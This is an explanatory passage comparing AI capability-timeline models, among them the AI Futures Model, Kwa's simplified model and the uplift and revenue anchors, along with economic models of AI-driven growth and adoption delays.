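The AI Futures Model divides a leading AI company's progress into three stages. The first ends with the *Automated Coder* (AC), AI so good at programming that the company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. The second ends with the *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR), which also matches the company's best researcher in research taste and makes human researchers unnecessary. The third ends with superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project defines as AI that is ahead of the best people by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

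The AI Futures Model uses METR's time horizons only once, to estimate how much effective compute an AC requires. Brendan Halstead, one of the model's builders, explains in the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that the model converts the trend in time horizons from calendar dates into effective compute, then extends it until the horizon is as long as an AC would need. In the model, the AC's arrival date then depends on how fast effective compute grows, so a chip shortage would delay it and AI that speeds up research would bring it forward.

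Kwa summarised the equations in the same discussion. The core is the growth law from the previous section, with research effort split in two:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

S′ = research effort × S^(1 − β)

Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and computing power, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87. Coding labour also has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the number of programmers only about doubles the speed of coding. As AI takes over the coding, computing power increasingly limits experiments, and further speedups in coding add little.

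Better research taste produces more progress from the same compute. In the December settings, an experiment chosen by a top researcher is worth 3.7 times as much as one chosen by a median researcher. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows and eventually exceeds the human range, which is why taste is the main driver of takeoff in this model.

### Where the five years came from

With Lifland's median settings, the April 2025 model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027, if each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. The new model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided the five years roughly as follows:

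| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter values, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments added as an input | 1 year |

Part of the two-year item comes from an assumption that the builders had not realised they were making. In the April model, AI that doubled the speed of research would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. Under the growth law, the extra progress uses up the easier ideas, so growth gradually returns to its old rate. With β at its median value of 0.315, a lasting doubling of research effort produces a one-time gain that eventually makes software about nine times as efficient as it would otherwise have been (2^(1/0.315) ≈ 9).

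The April model also overestimated how much AI would speed up AI development before the superhuman coder arrived. Half of the overestimate came from the mistake in the speed-up formula that titotal's critique had exposed, and half from an optimistic interpolation between the starting and final speed-ups.

The 80 percent time horizon had grown more slowly than Lifland's old settings implied, which accounts for 0.6 years of the five. Another three years came from changes to the equations, which the forecasters could have made in April 2025 with the data they already had.

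Many readers nevertheless took the new dates as evidence of how fast AI was progressing. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct coverage in several newspapers. Some had compared the old forecast's most likely year with the new forecast's median. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, the median falls well after the most likely year, so that comparison exaggerates the delay. Others had attributed Lifland's settings to Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, who expects AI to advance faster than Lifland does.

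### Whether taste alone can drive an explosion

After AI has taken over research, the model can be reduced to the contest between effort and difficulty from the previous section. Suppose that computing power and coding stop improving and only taste gets better. Let m measure how fast taste rises with software efficiency. In Lifland's median case m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so difficulty wins. Making research twice as fast through taste alone takes a 16-fold gain in efficiency, and each such doubling takes

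2^(β/m − 1) = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) = 1.2

times as long as the one before. In the April 2025 model, each took only about 0.7 times as long.

The median case is close to the line between slowing and accelerating, however. In 38 percent of Lifland's simulated runs the doublings get faster, and in 17 percent the doubling times shrink at least as quickly as in the April model. Kokotajlo's settings fall on the accelerating side. His median for the rate at which AI's taste improves was 3.0, against Lifland's 2.1. That difference, less than a factor of 1.5, is enough to turn a slowing process into an accelerating one. Putting 3.0 into the formula and changing nothing else raises m to about 0.35, and each doubling then takes about 7 percent less time than the last.

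Neither had much evidence to go on. They estimated the rate from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. Lifland said in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, that essentially nobody had studied the question in public. By August 2026, an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research had led him to raise the rate of improvement from 2.1 to 2.3 and the top researcher's advantage from 3.7 to 4. By the same arithmetic, each doubling would then take about 7 percent longer than the last, instead of 20 percent.

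Superintelligence can still arrive quickly without such an explosion, because the company keeps adding computers. In December, Lifland's results from the model showed a 26 percent chance that superintelligence would follow the AC within a year and a 43 percent chance that it would within three years. He raised these to 30 and 60 percent. The model leaves out AI that designs and builds hardware, and he thought this would matter most in the slower runs. Early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together in the simulations, since the same settings favour both. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this was right. He suggested that if the milestones come late, vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast.

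He trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines, and he thought arguments about how to model takeoff mattered more at this stage than evidence about any parameter.

### Kwa's eight parameters

Kwa kept the growth law and discarded most of what surrounds it. His model has no time horizons and no separate research taste. It tracks f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

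f = 1 / (1 + (E / CS)^v)

L is the human workforce, C is computing power, and CS is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation increases with further progress. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and computing power.

The term 1/(1 − f) comes from Amdahl's law in computer engineering and equals the lower end of Davidson's range for the gain from automation. Kwa assumes that nobody has to wait for tasks AI can do, so a job goes ten times as fast when AI does nine tenths of the work.

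At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69. The last column shows what the extra labour does for research when computing power stays the same:

| Share of tasks automated | Speed-up of labour, 1/(1 − f) | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 1.33 times | 1.06 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 1.16 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 1.6 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times | 2.6 times |
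| 99.9 percent | 1,000 times | 4.3 times |

Kwa projects that computing power will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029. With ζ at 0.69, one year of that growth multiplies research output by 1.9, more than going from no automation to 90 percent automation does. AI's contribution to its own development is therefore minor in this model. Most of the progress comes from growth in computing power, which Kwa sets as an input instead of having the model calculate it.

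He meant several of the assumptions to be conservative. In his model, AI never automates all of the work, however capable it becomes, doing more of one task can't make up for a shortage of another, and capabilities don't grow superexponentially on their own, as time horizons can in the AI Futures Model. One simplification is less conservative, because it lets labour and computing power substitute for each other a little more easily than they do there.

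The date for 99 percent automation can be checked by hand. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25 and 50 percent of research tasks in January 2026. With v at its midpoint, going from the middle of that range to 99 percent takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. He put software progress at 5-fold a year, which combined with 2.6-fold growth in computing power makes effective compute grow 13-fold a year. At that pace the increase takes 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. In the full model, computing power grows more slowly after 2029, and the median date is late 2032 according to the note's introduction, or mid-2032 according to its list of results.

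Epoch AI's estimate of software progress, which corrected the Bio Anchors forecast, was only 3-fold a year. Using it in the hand calculation adds about 17 months. Kwa names two key uncertainties, the measurement of algorithmic progress and how effective compute translates into automation of real tasks. Going from automating half of the tasks to 99 percent takes a thousandfold increase in effective compute at one end of his range for v and more than a 200 million-fold increase at the other.

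Even so, he found it hard to get very late dates. Setting β at 0.9, near the top of its range, gives 2034. Slowing automation alone delays the milestone past 2036 only near the slow end of its range. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. By a wall he meant something like growth in computing power and staff slowing around 2030, with no new architecture and no new way to turn resources into better AI. His model already projects a milder slowdown in that growth, but it cannot represent the other conditions.

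### The parameter worth twenty-one years

Kwa wrote a new model because of one setting in the old one. This setting specifies how much more or less effective compute each doubling of the time horizon requires than the one before. He found that varying it could move the AC from 2028 to 2049.

Others got similar results. In the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a member of the project set each doubling to take just 1 percent less time than the last, and the AC arrived in January 2040. But Kokotajlo's forecast moved only five years later, from 2029 to 2034, when he switched his own version to steady doubling. The trend's shape mattered less in his version because the trend had less far to run. He had set the time horizon an AC needs at three years of human work, while Lifland's median was 125 years.

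Lifland told AXRP that computing power and staff will grow much more slowly in the 2030s if AI hasn't taken over research by then. This slowdown also pushes late forecasts later, because a difference in the curve that would add a few years at the present pace of growth can add a decade or more once growth slows.

Kwa doubted that anyone could estimate this parameter, because nobody knows exactly what a time horizon of several years means. Long projects involve feedback from managers and many interacting details that short tasks don't have. It isn't clear whether an AI with a three-year horizon does a three-year job with the usual supervision or with less. He suggested instead measuring *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work.

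### What the extra twenty-five parameters buy

Kwa's model is small enough that a reader can find out in a few minutes why it gives 2032. The AI Futures Model is too large for that, and Kwa said he had to trust whoever had estimated its many parameters. He couldn't find all the equations in one place and had to ask an AI system to compile them. Readers need to be able to check a model's equations, as the mistake in the April 2025 model's speed-up formula shows.

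The AI Futures Model's extra parameters let it address questions that Kwa's simpler model can't. Kwa's model doesn't represent research taste separately, so it has no mechanism for driving progress after people drop out of research, and he offers it only as a model of timelines. It also can't distinguish a company short of programmers from one short of good ideas. The AI Futures Project replied to the point about the number of parameters that only a handful matter much. Its website has sliders for the five most influential ones and lets users switch some features off.

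The small model's narrower range of dates is less of an achievement than it seems, because Kwa left out the question of whether time horizons grow superexponentially rather than resolving it. He instead assumed an S-shaped curve for automation, in which each tenfold gain in effective compute eventually automates a constant fraction of the remaining work. That assumption could be wrong, since the last tenth of research may consist of far harder tasks than the rest, which would make the curve flatten early. The AI Futures Model has a parameter for the shape of the distribution of task difficulty, but Kwa's runs all use one shape. He describes his parameter values as educated guesses, drawn partly from other timelines models, and he didn't put much weight on the exact date. He would have liked to test the model on past data, but there was too little automation before 2025.

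The agreement between the two models is also not strong evidence for either. Kwa built his model from the AI Futures Model's equations, and his projection of computing power after 2030 approximates that model's, so an error in the shared parts would affect both. Kwa did show that much of the AI Futures Model's detail makes little difference to its timelines.

### Two authors with one model

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same program and the same data but have never agreed on a date. After the release of the AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's median for the AC was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

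New measurements accounted for much of the April change. METR had released version 1.1 of its time horizons, which showed a faster trend, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had stayed on that trend. Kokotajlo cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon an AC needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That model counted twice in his forecast, as a point on the trend and as a reason to lower the horizon required. Counting it twice can be legitimate if AI with a given horizon turns out to be more useful than expected, but the lower requirement rests on his judgement rather than on a measurement.

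A reader asked what explained the remaining gap, and Lifland answered by changing Kokotajlo's settings to his own one at a time, as he describes on the AI Futures Project's blog:

| Settings | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | June 2028 |
| With Lifland's doubling time, 4.5 months instead of 4 | October 2028 |
| And with his required horizon, 125 years instead of 1 | December 2029 |
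| All of Lifland's medians | November 2029 |

Two parameters account for the whole difference between the two runs, and the effects of the other 31 roughly cancel out. Most of the difference comes from the required horizon. Going from a horizon of 1 year to 125 years takes seven doublings, which would last 31 months at a steady 4.5 months each. They take 14 months here because later doublings are shorter and AI is by then speeding up research.

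According to Lifland, Kokotajlo thinks an AC can be less reliable, and that the jobs it must take over are shorter than they look because many consist of work that people do in parallel. Kwa thought even three years was far more than AI would need before experiments and taste, rather than coding, limited research. Kokotajlo agreed with Kwa about the figure of 125. None of them could point to a measurement that would settle the disagreement.

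The runs' results differ by 17 months and the published medians by about two years, so adjustments made outside the model account for several months of the gap. Lifland adds time for mistakes he hasn't found and for shortages of training data. Kokotajlo has a stronger intuition that coding agents are close to the forecast milestone. Readers can still use the large model to locate the disagreement, while the two dates alone would show only that one forecaster was more cautious.

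Models have also shifted the forecasters' timelines in both directions. Early results from the *AI 2027* model helped move Lifland's median for AGI from 2035 to 2032 at the end of 2024. Corrections to that model moved it from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025. That November, early results from the AI Futures Model returned it to 2035, where it had been in mid-2024. Revisions to the models explain most of these changes.

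Subtracting one of these medians from another can mislead readers about the length of the takeoff. Lifland told AXRP that his median was 2032 for the AC and 2035 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, yet his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years, less than half the three-year difference. The wait for the AC and the wait from there to expert-level AI both have a long tail of slow outcomes, which makes the median total wait longer than the sum of the two median waits.

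### Anchoring the model to uplift and revenue

In December, Kokotajlo wrote that he would prefer to extrapolate coding uplift rather than time horizons if someone had measured uplift every six months. By August 2026, a little more data was available. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) kept the time horizon as one way to set the effective compute an AC requires, and added two others, one based on uplift and one on revenue.

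A stripped-down version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity to extrapolate is the excess over 1. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at the leading companies 2 times as fast, that the excess was doubling every 5 months, and that an AC corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19:

5 × log₂(19 / 1) = 5 × 4.25 = 21 months

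Counting from August 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028. Changing one number at a time gives:

| Change | Months to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| An AC needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |
| Uplift is already 4 | 13 |
| Uplift is only 1.04 | 44 |
| The excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| The excess doubles every 10 months | 42 |

The target is the least troublesome of the three. An uplift of 32, which the full model implies, adds less than one extra doubling, whereas the dispute over the required time horizon spanned about seven. This is the main reason the forecasters gave uplift the most weight.

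The other two inputs are much shakier. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 comes from a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this was an underestimate, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey of April 2026, the geometric mean uplift was 4. A survey seven months earlier had given 1.25, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months, because the newest model in the later survey was ahead of the long-term trend. Kokotajlo then settled on 5 months, deferring to colleagues who felt that progress was slower.

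Those surveys are hard to compare. The first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent. The forecasters accept that employees probably exaggerate, but argue that this doesn't affect the doubling time as long as the exaggeration isn't growing. That is true if people inflate the excess over 1 by a constant factor. If they instead inflate the whole figure by, say, 20 percent, the true uplift rose from 1.04 to 3.3, and the excess doubled about every five weeks instead of every two months. The doubling time changes this much because, when uplift is close to 1, a small error in it is a large proportional error in the excess.

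A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that however much AI speeds up programmers, a company still needs them if AI can't work without them. The project replied that AI is gradually taking over more of the work, so uplift indicates how close it is to doing all of it. Under Kwa's formula, a 20-fold speed-up corresponds to 95 percent automation, which leaves people doing 5 percent of the work. Whether the company could then do without them depends on whether AI can do that 5 percent at all, even slowly and expensively, and uplift alone doesn't measure that.

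Kwa's model is closely related to this one through the same formula. In his equations the excess, 1/(1 − f) − 1, equals (CS/E)^v, so it grows exponentially whenever effective compute does. At his midpoint values the excess doubles about every 9 months, and the uplift in August 2026 is 2, the same as Kokotajlo's estimate. If this early pace continued, the uplift would reach 20 in late 2029. Kwa's forecast of 2032 and Kokotajlo's of 2028 therefore start from nearly the same estimate of current uplift. They differ because Kwa forecasts the date of 99 percent automation instead of 95, expects slower doubling, and assumes that growth in computing power slows after 2029. The comparison is rough, since Kwa's tasks cover all AI research and Kokotajlo's uplift covers only coding.

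The AI Futures Project fitted a curve relating the leading developer's annualised revenue to its score on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points, about what the index gains in a year. The forecasters extended the curve to the revenue they would expect of a company that had just built an AC. They didn't think tenfold annual growth would last, and used 5- to 7-fold as the current rate. Growth of 6-fold a year instead of 10-fold adds about seven months to each hundredfold increase in revenue still to come.

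In December Lifland had called revenue much weaker evidence than the model, because startups' growth usually slows as they get bigger. Some readers of the August update trusted revenue the least of the three. One pointed out that much AI revenue came from trial projects and from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers, so sales could keep growing even if capabilities didn't improve. Another noted that competition could hold revenue down during rapid progress in capabilities.

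### Are three anchors three pieces of evidence?

All three methods gave similar dates for the AC, and Kokotajlo was struck that they had done so "independently". He had guessed the parameters without working out what they implied, and took the agreement as some reason for more confidence. His median became November 2027, compared with January 2030 for Lifland and January 2029 for Halstead.

This argument has some merit, because METR's tests, employee surveys and company accounts are different kinds of data with different faults. The time-horizon trend could have pointed to 2028 and revenue to 2045, and the forecasters would then have had to explain the difference.

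But each date depends only partly on the data. It also depends on judgments, all made by the same people, about what time horizon, uplift and revenue an AC corresponds to and how far to discount the recent pace. Someone who already expects an AC within two years will tend to think the values that imply this are plausible. The AI Futures Project admits that its members may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, although they tried not to look at results while choosing values. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his own uplift parameters.

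The three methods also share the rest of the model. Each one determines only how much effective compute an AC requires, and the same projection of computing power, staff and software progress then converts that amount into a date. If investment in data centres falls short, all three dates move later. The data behind the methods are not entirely independent either, because the success of coding agents in early 2026 raised time horizons, reported uplift and revenue at the same time.

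Suppose three forecasting methods each have a typical error of two years. If their errors are independent, averaging the three forecasts reduces the typical error to about 1.2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces it only to about 1.9 years, so the second and third methods add almost nothing.

Kokotajlo cited another convergence. The forecasters had found that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the pace in the *AI 2027* story. The story has coding automated at the start of 2027, so at 75 percent of that pace the AC would arrive in mid-2027. This calculation lengthens the time to a date that the same group had chosen. If the story had put the automation of coding in 2035 and described the first year the same way, the same observations would have given 2038.

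The August forecasts also changed slightly in meaning, because they now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down. The authors had not previously been clear, even among themselves, about whether their forecasts allowed for such a slowdown, so some of the change since April could come from the new assumption.

The gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts is probably the best guide to how much the new anchors settled. It was about two years in April and 26 months in August, after both had adopted two additional sources of evidence. Their uncertainty differs even more. Kokotajlo gave a 90 percent chance of an AC by April 2030, and Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070. When a reader pointed out in the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the two weren't converging, Lifland agreed that this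 was somewhat concerning. Three different methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, but he and Lifland ended up more than two years apart using the same methods, as one would expect if the dates depended more on who chose the parameters than on which trend they extended.

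## Economic models: small productivity gains or explosive growth

The AI Futures Project's models forecast what AI will be able to do. Economists have estimated how much more the world would then produce, and their estimates differ even more than the forecast dates do. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) puts the gain in productivity at no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percent a year. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) gave about even odds that widespread automation would make the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year at some point this century.

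### Acemoglu's multiplication

Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, starts from a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how savings in parts of an economy add up. If a new technology makes some tasks cheaper, then

rise in productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means output from a given amount of labour and capital, and each task counts in proportion to its share of GDP.

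He estimated that AI could do or help with about 20 percent of tasks, and that companies would find this profitable for about 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. In experiments, AI tools had cut labour costs by about 27 percent. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving is 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives 0.66 percent. He thought even this might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and easy to judge.

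The multiplication is hard to fault for small changes, but the result depends on holding both numbers fixed for a decade. The 20 percent comes from a 2023 assessment of language models, made before coding agents existed in any useful form. The calculation also leaves out any effect of AI on scientific research. The table shows what happens when the two numbers rise:

| Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years | Gain per year |
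|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 percent | 14.4 percent | 0.66 percent | 0.07 percent |
| 20 percent | 14.4 percent | 2.9 percent | 0.3 percent |
| 50 percent | 14.4 percent | 7.2 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 25 percent | 2.3 percent |

Economists using Acemoglu's approach have also reached much larger estimates. According to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times his figure.

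No row comes near 30 percent a year. This is partly because the formula becomes inaccurate when savings are large, but mainly because it counts only the savings on work the economy already does and doesn't let the workforce grow. Forecasts of explosive growth come from models in which companies can build more workers.

### GATE: output that buys more AI

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) is the most detailed of these. Investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and algorithms, which increase effective compute. Some of that compute trains AI, and more training lets AI do a larger share of tasks. The rest runs "digital workers" on the tasks AI can already do. These workers raise output, part of which pays for more chips and research.

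In the model, an imaginary planner who foresees the whole path of automation chooses how much to invest to maximise a typical household's lifetime welfare. The model assumes that automating every task requires 10³⁶·⁵ operations, a figure Epoch AI took from Cotra's Bio Anchors report. Running a trained system for longer can replace up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of that computation. This leaves a gap of about 8.3 orders of magnitude between the largest training run of early 2025 and full automation. At the growth rate in Crox's re-run of Davidson's model, 10.7-fold a year, AI would close that gap around 2033.

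Epoch AI itself gives a looser date. It found that even with modest returns to research, the world could assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. During automation, the economy grows at 2 to 20 times its usual 3 percent a year.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, were surprised by how early growth accelerates. At the default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent when AI can do somewhere between 50 and 70 percent of tasks. They then added three obstacles: AI developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who can't move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent around full automation.

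The dates are much less believable. The default run has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also has the planner investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and more than a hundred times what major AI companies had spent the year before. The planner invests this much because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and digital workers could eventually do all their work. Adding weaker research incentives and doubtful investors to the model still leaves the initial investment at 15 percent of world output, down from 24 percent.

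Potlogea and Ho couldn't identify the main reason for the mismatch. They take it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but admit that investors may be considering something the model omits. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since investment was the first of the model's outputs that anyone could check against reality. The mismatch casts more doubt on GATE's dates than on its link between automation and growth, although that link also depends on having enough chips to run the digital workers.

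Epoch AI warns that the results are not its forecasts and that readers should treat them as qualitative. Some of the model's simplifications make growth too slow, such as leaving out technical progress outside AI. Others make it too fast, such as assuming that digital workers can do physical work without robots and that training data never runs short. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, was most concerned that it fixes how much people and AI complement each other. He points out that AI that now does routine work for experienced employees, and makes them more valuable, might later supervise or replace them.

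### What it takes to grow by 30 percent a year

GATE reaches explosive growth by multiplying workers, and Erdil and Besiroglu show that more workers can produce such growth without any new technology. They assume that an AI matching a person would need as much computation as a brain, about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 2023 prices, one such worker would cost about $15,000 to build. In their model, if AI workers can do any job, the economy grows by more than 30 percent a year as long as it reinvests at least 20 percent of its output, as rich countries ordinarily do.

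The result depends heavily on the estimate for the brain. If the correct figure is 10¹⁶, each worker costs $150,000, and the economy would have to reinvest everything it produced. But the price of computing hardware was halving about every 2.5 years, which would offset a tenfold higher estimate in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

Adding technical progress brings back the feedback loop behind the extrapolations of world output. Growth would accelerate if doubling all the machines and AI workers raised output at least 1.6-fold, even with ideas getting harder to find at the rate measured for the United States. Economists usually assume that doubling every input doubles output, so growth could still accelerate if shortages of land or energy kept the increase somewhat below that.

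Their remaining argument allows people to keep some of the work. Suppose AI does unlimited amounts of every task except a fraction u, and everyone moves to those remaining tasks. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/u)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If people keep a tenth of tasks and σ is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. This happens only once, but if it takes less than about 17 years, growth averages more than 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the weakest of their arguments, because AI labour would not be unlimited. They estimated that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers.

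The same formula shows how growth could stay lower. If humans keep doing a quarter of all tasks because nobody trusts AI with them, and σ is one third, output rises only eightfold. Growth then averages less than 30 percent a year if the change takes longer than eight years. Erdil and Besiroglu thought both values pessimistic. They thought it unlikely that distrust of AI, regulation, shortages of land and energy, or slow automation would prevent explosive growth on its own. They also warned against treating these objections as independent, since a low σ strengthens several of them at once.

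Slow automation could still lead to fast growth eventually, because the last tasks left to people limit total output and automating them raises it the most. If σ is 0.5 and AI takes over another 1 percent of the original tasks every year, output grows by 2 percent in the first year and by 4 percent in the year after AI has reached half of all tasks. It grows by 23 percent when people have only a tenth of the tasks left, and by 56 percent when they have a twentieth left.

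### Weak links

Baumol's cost disease describes the long wait before that point. When some activities become much more productive and others don't, the others take up a growing share of spending and slow the whole economy. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford call these lagging activities weak links.

They show that even unlimited productivity in some kinds of work can add little to GDP. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. If AI did all of that work at no cost and in unlimited quantity, GDP would rise by about 2 percent with σ at 0.5, and by less at their preferred value of 0.3. If AI did the same for half of all paid work, which makes up about a third of GDP, the result at 0.3 would be a one-time rise of less than 20 percent. In GATE, by contrast, output grows by more than 20 percent every year when AI can do 30 percent of tasks.

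Part of the difference comes from σ, which is about 0.61 in GATE. Another part comes from what happens to the workers AI replaces. The Stanford exercise leaves the amount of work on the remaining tasks unchanged, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu's formula moves everyone there. If s is the share of the economy that AI takes over, output without this movement rises by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

and the movement multiplies the result by another 1/(1 − s). The table gives output relative to the starting level when AI does its share in unlimited amounts:

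| σ | AI does a third, workers idle | AI does a third, workers move | AI does 90 percent, workers idle | AI does 90 percent, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.61 (GATE) | 1.9 | 2.8 | 35 | 350 |

The largest figure is little more than twice the smallest when a third of the economy is automated, but about 130 times the smallest when 90 percent is automated. The value of σ therefore matters much more for forecasts of a nearly automated economy than for forecasts of the next few years, but the evidence for that value comes from economies in which people still did much of the work.

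Jones and Tonetti's full model does let workers move, and it includes the research loop. If machines keep improving at tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, the gap Jones and Tonetti estimate for American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the gap is 9.5 points, as in the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. In a variant where people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people themselves improve, an assumed 0.5 percent a year.

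Weak links delay the explosion in this model, but prevent it only if some tasks can never be automated. The length of the delay is uncertain. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarised a February version in which explosive growth was 75 years away. The economists asked ChatGPT how many tasks machines had taken over since 1950, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, their estimate of the gap for American business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

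Critics of the Stanford model mostly accept its arithmetic but dispute its assumptions. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the faster Stanford scenario, mainly because it forecasts earlier automation. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) notes that new ideas in the model improve all tasks together, whereas companies would have strong reasons to work on whichever task was holding them back. The model also fixes investment in machines at 20 percent of output. GATE's planner invests more as AI becomes more valuable, but given the $25 trillion figure, it seems to invest too much.

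### How long capable AI takes to spread

In Jones and Tonetti's model, companies replace a worker as soon as a machine is cheaper. GATE also leaves out adoption delays, as Potlogea and Ho acknowledge. These delays are central to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed economies over decades.

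They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products and getting people to adopt them. Rapid progress in methods doesn't guarantee rapid progress in products or adoption. Passing the bar exam is little evidence that an AI can do a lawyer's daily work, and developers often discover what a product lacks only by watching people use it. Where mistakes are costly, this learning has to go slowly. They cite a widely used hospital system for predicting sepsis that turned out to miss two thirds of cases.

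Organisations then have to change. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came almost 40 years after the first power stations, when owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish trying a technology from relying on it. A 2024 survey found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor think that as AI takes over more tasks, more people's jobs will be to specify and supervise what it does, partly because companies and regulators will insist on it.

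The argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and other institutions where a failure harms people outside the organization that chose to use AI. It is weaker for AI research, because the companies that build the best systems are also the first to use them. Slow adoption elsewhere would reduce their revenue but not directly slow the research loop.

Scott Alexander estimates the delay in *My AI Opinions* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. His "diffusion gap" runs from the arrival of AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs to the time when AI actually does half of them. He gives a 25 percent chance that the gap lasts less than 3 years and a 50 percent chance that it lasts less than 10. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs, and he notes that AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way.

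Alexander expects a shorter gap mainly because AI could do the work of adoption. A company that bought computers had to hire people to install them, secure them and train its staff, but a capable AI could do all of that itself. His main reason for a longer gap is regulation, though he points out that it has delayed Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years. His median estimate is four years for AI to go from doing most knowledge work to surpassing the greatest human experts in most fields. If that is right, the systems companies are still adopting in year ten will be far more capable than those they started with, which never happened with electric motors.

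Delays in adopting AI can postpone growth or slow it. If every company adopts AI ten years after it becomes capable, growth comes ten years later but is just as fast. If some adopt it at once and others take decades, growth is slower. A 100-fold increase in output requires growth of 58 percent a year if it takes 10 years, 26 percent if it takes 20, and 12 percent if it takes 40. Alexander estimates the time until AI does half of knowledge work, but not how long the other half would take.

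### Forecasts under the same scenario

These disagreements are partly about what AI will be able to do and partly about the economic value of its abilities. Acemoglu's small figure depends on AI affecting few tasks. Jones expects AI's capabilities to keep growing very rapidly, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), but still forecasts modest economic growth in the medium term. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he explains that computers can invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

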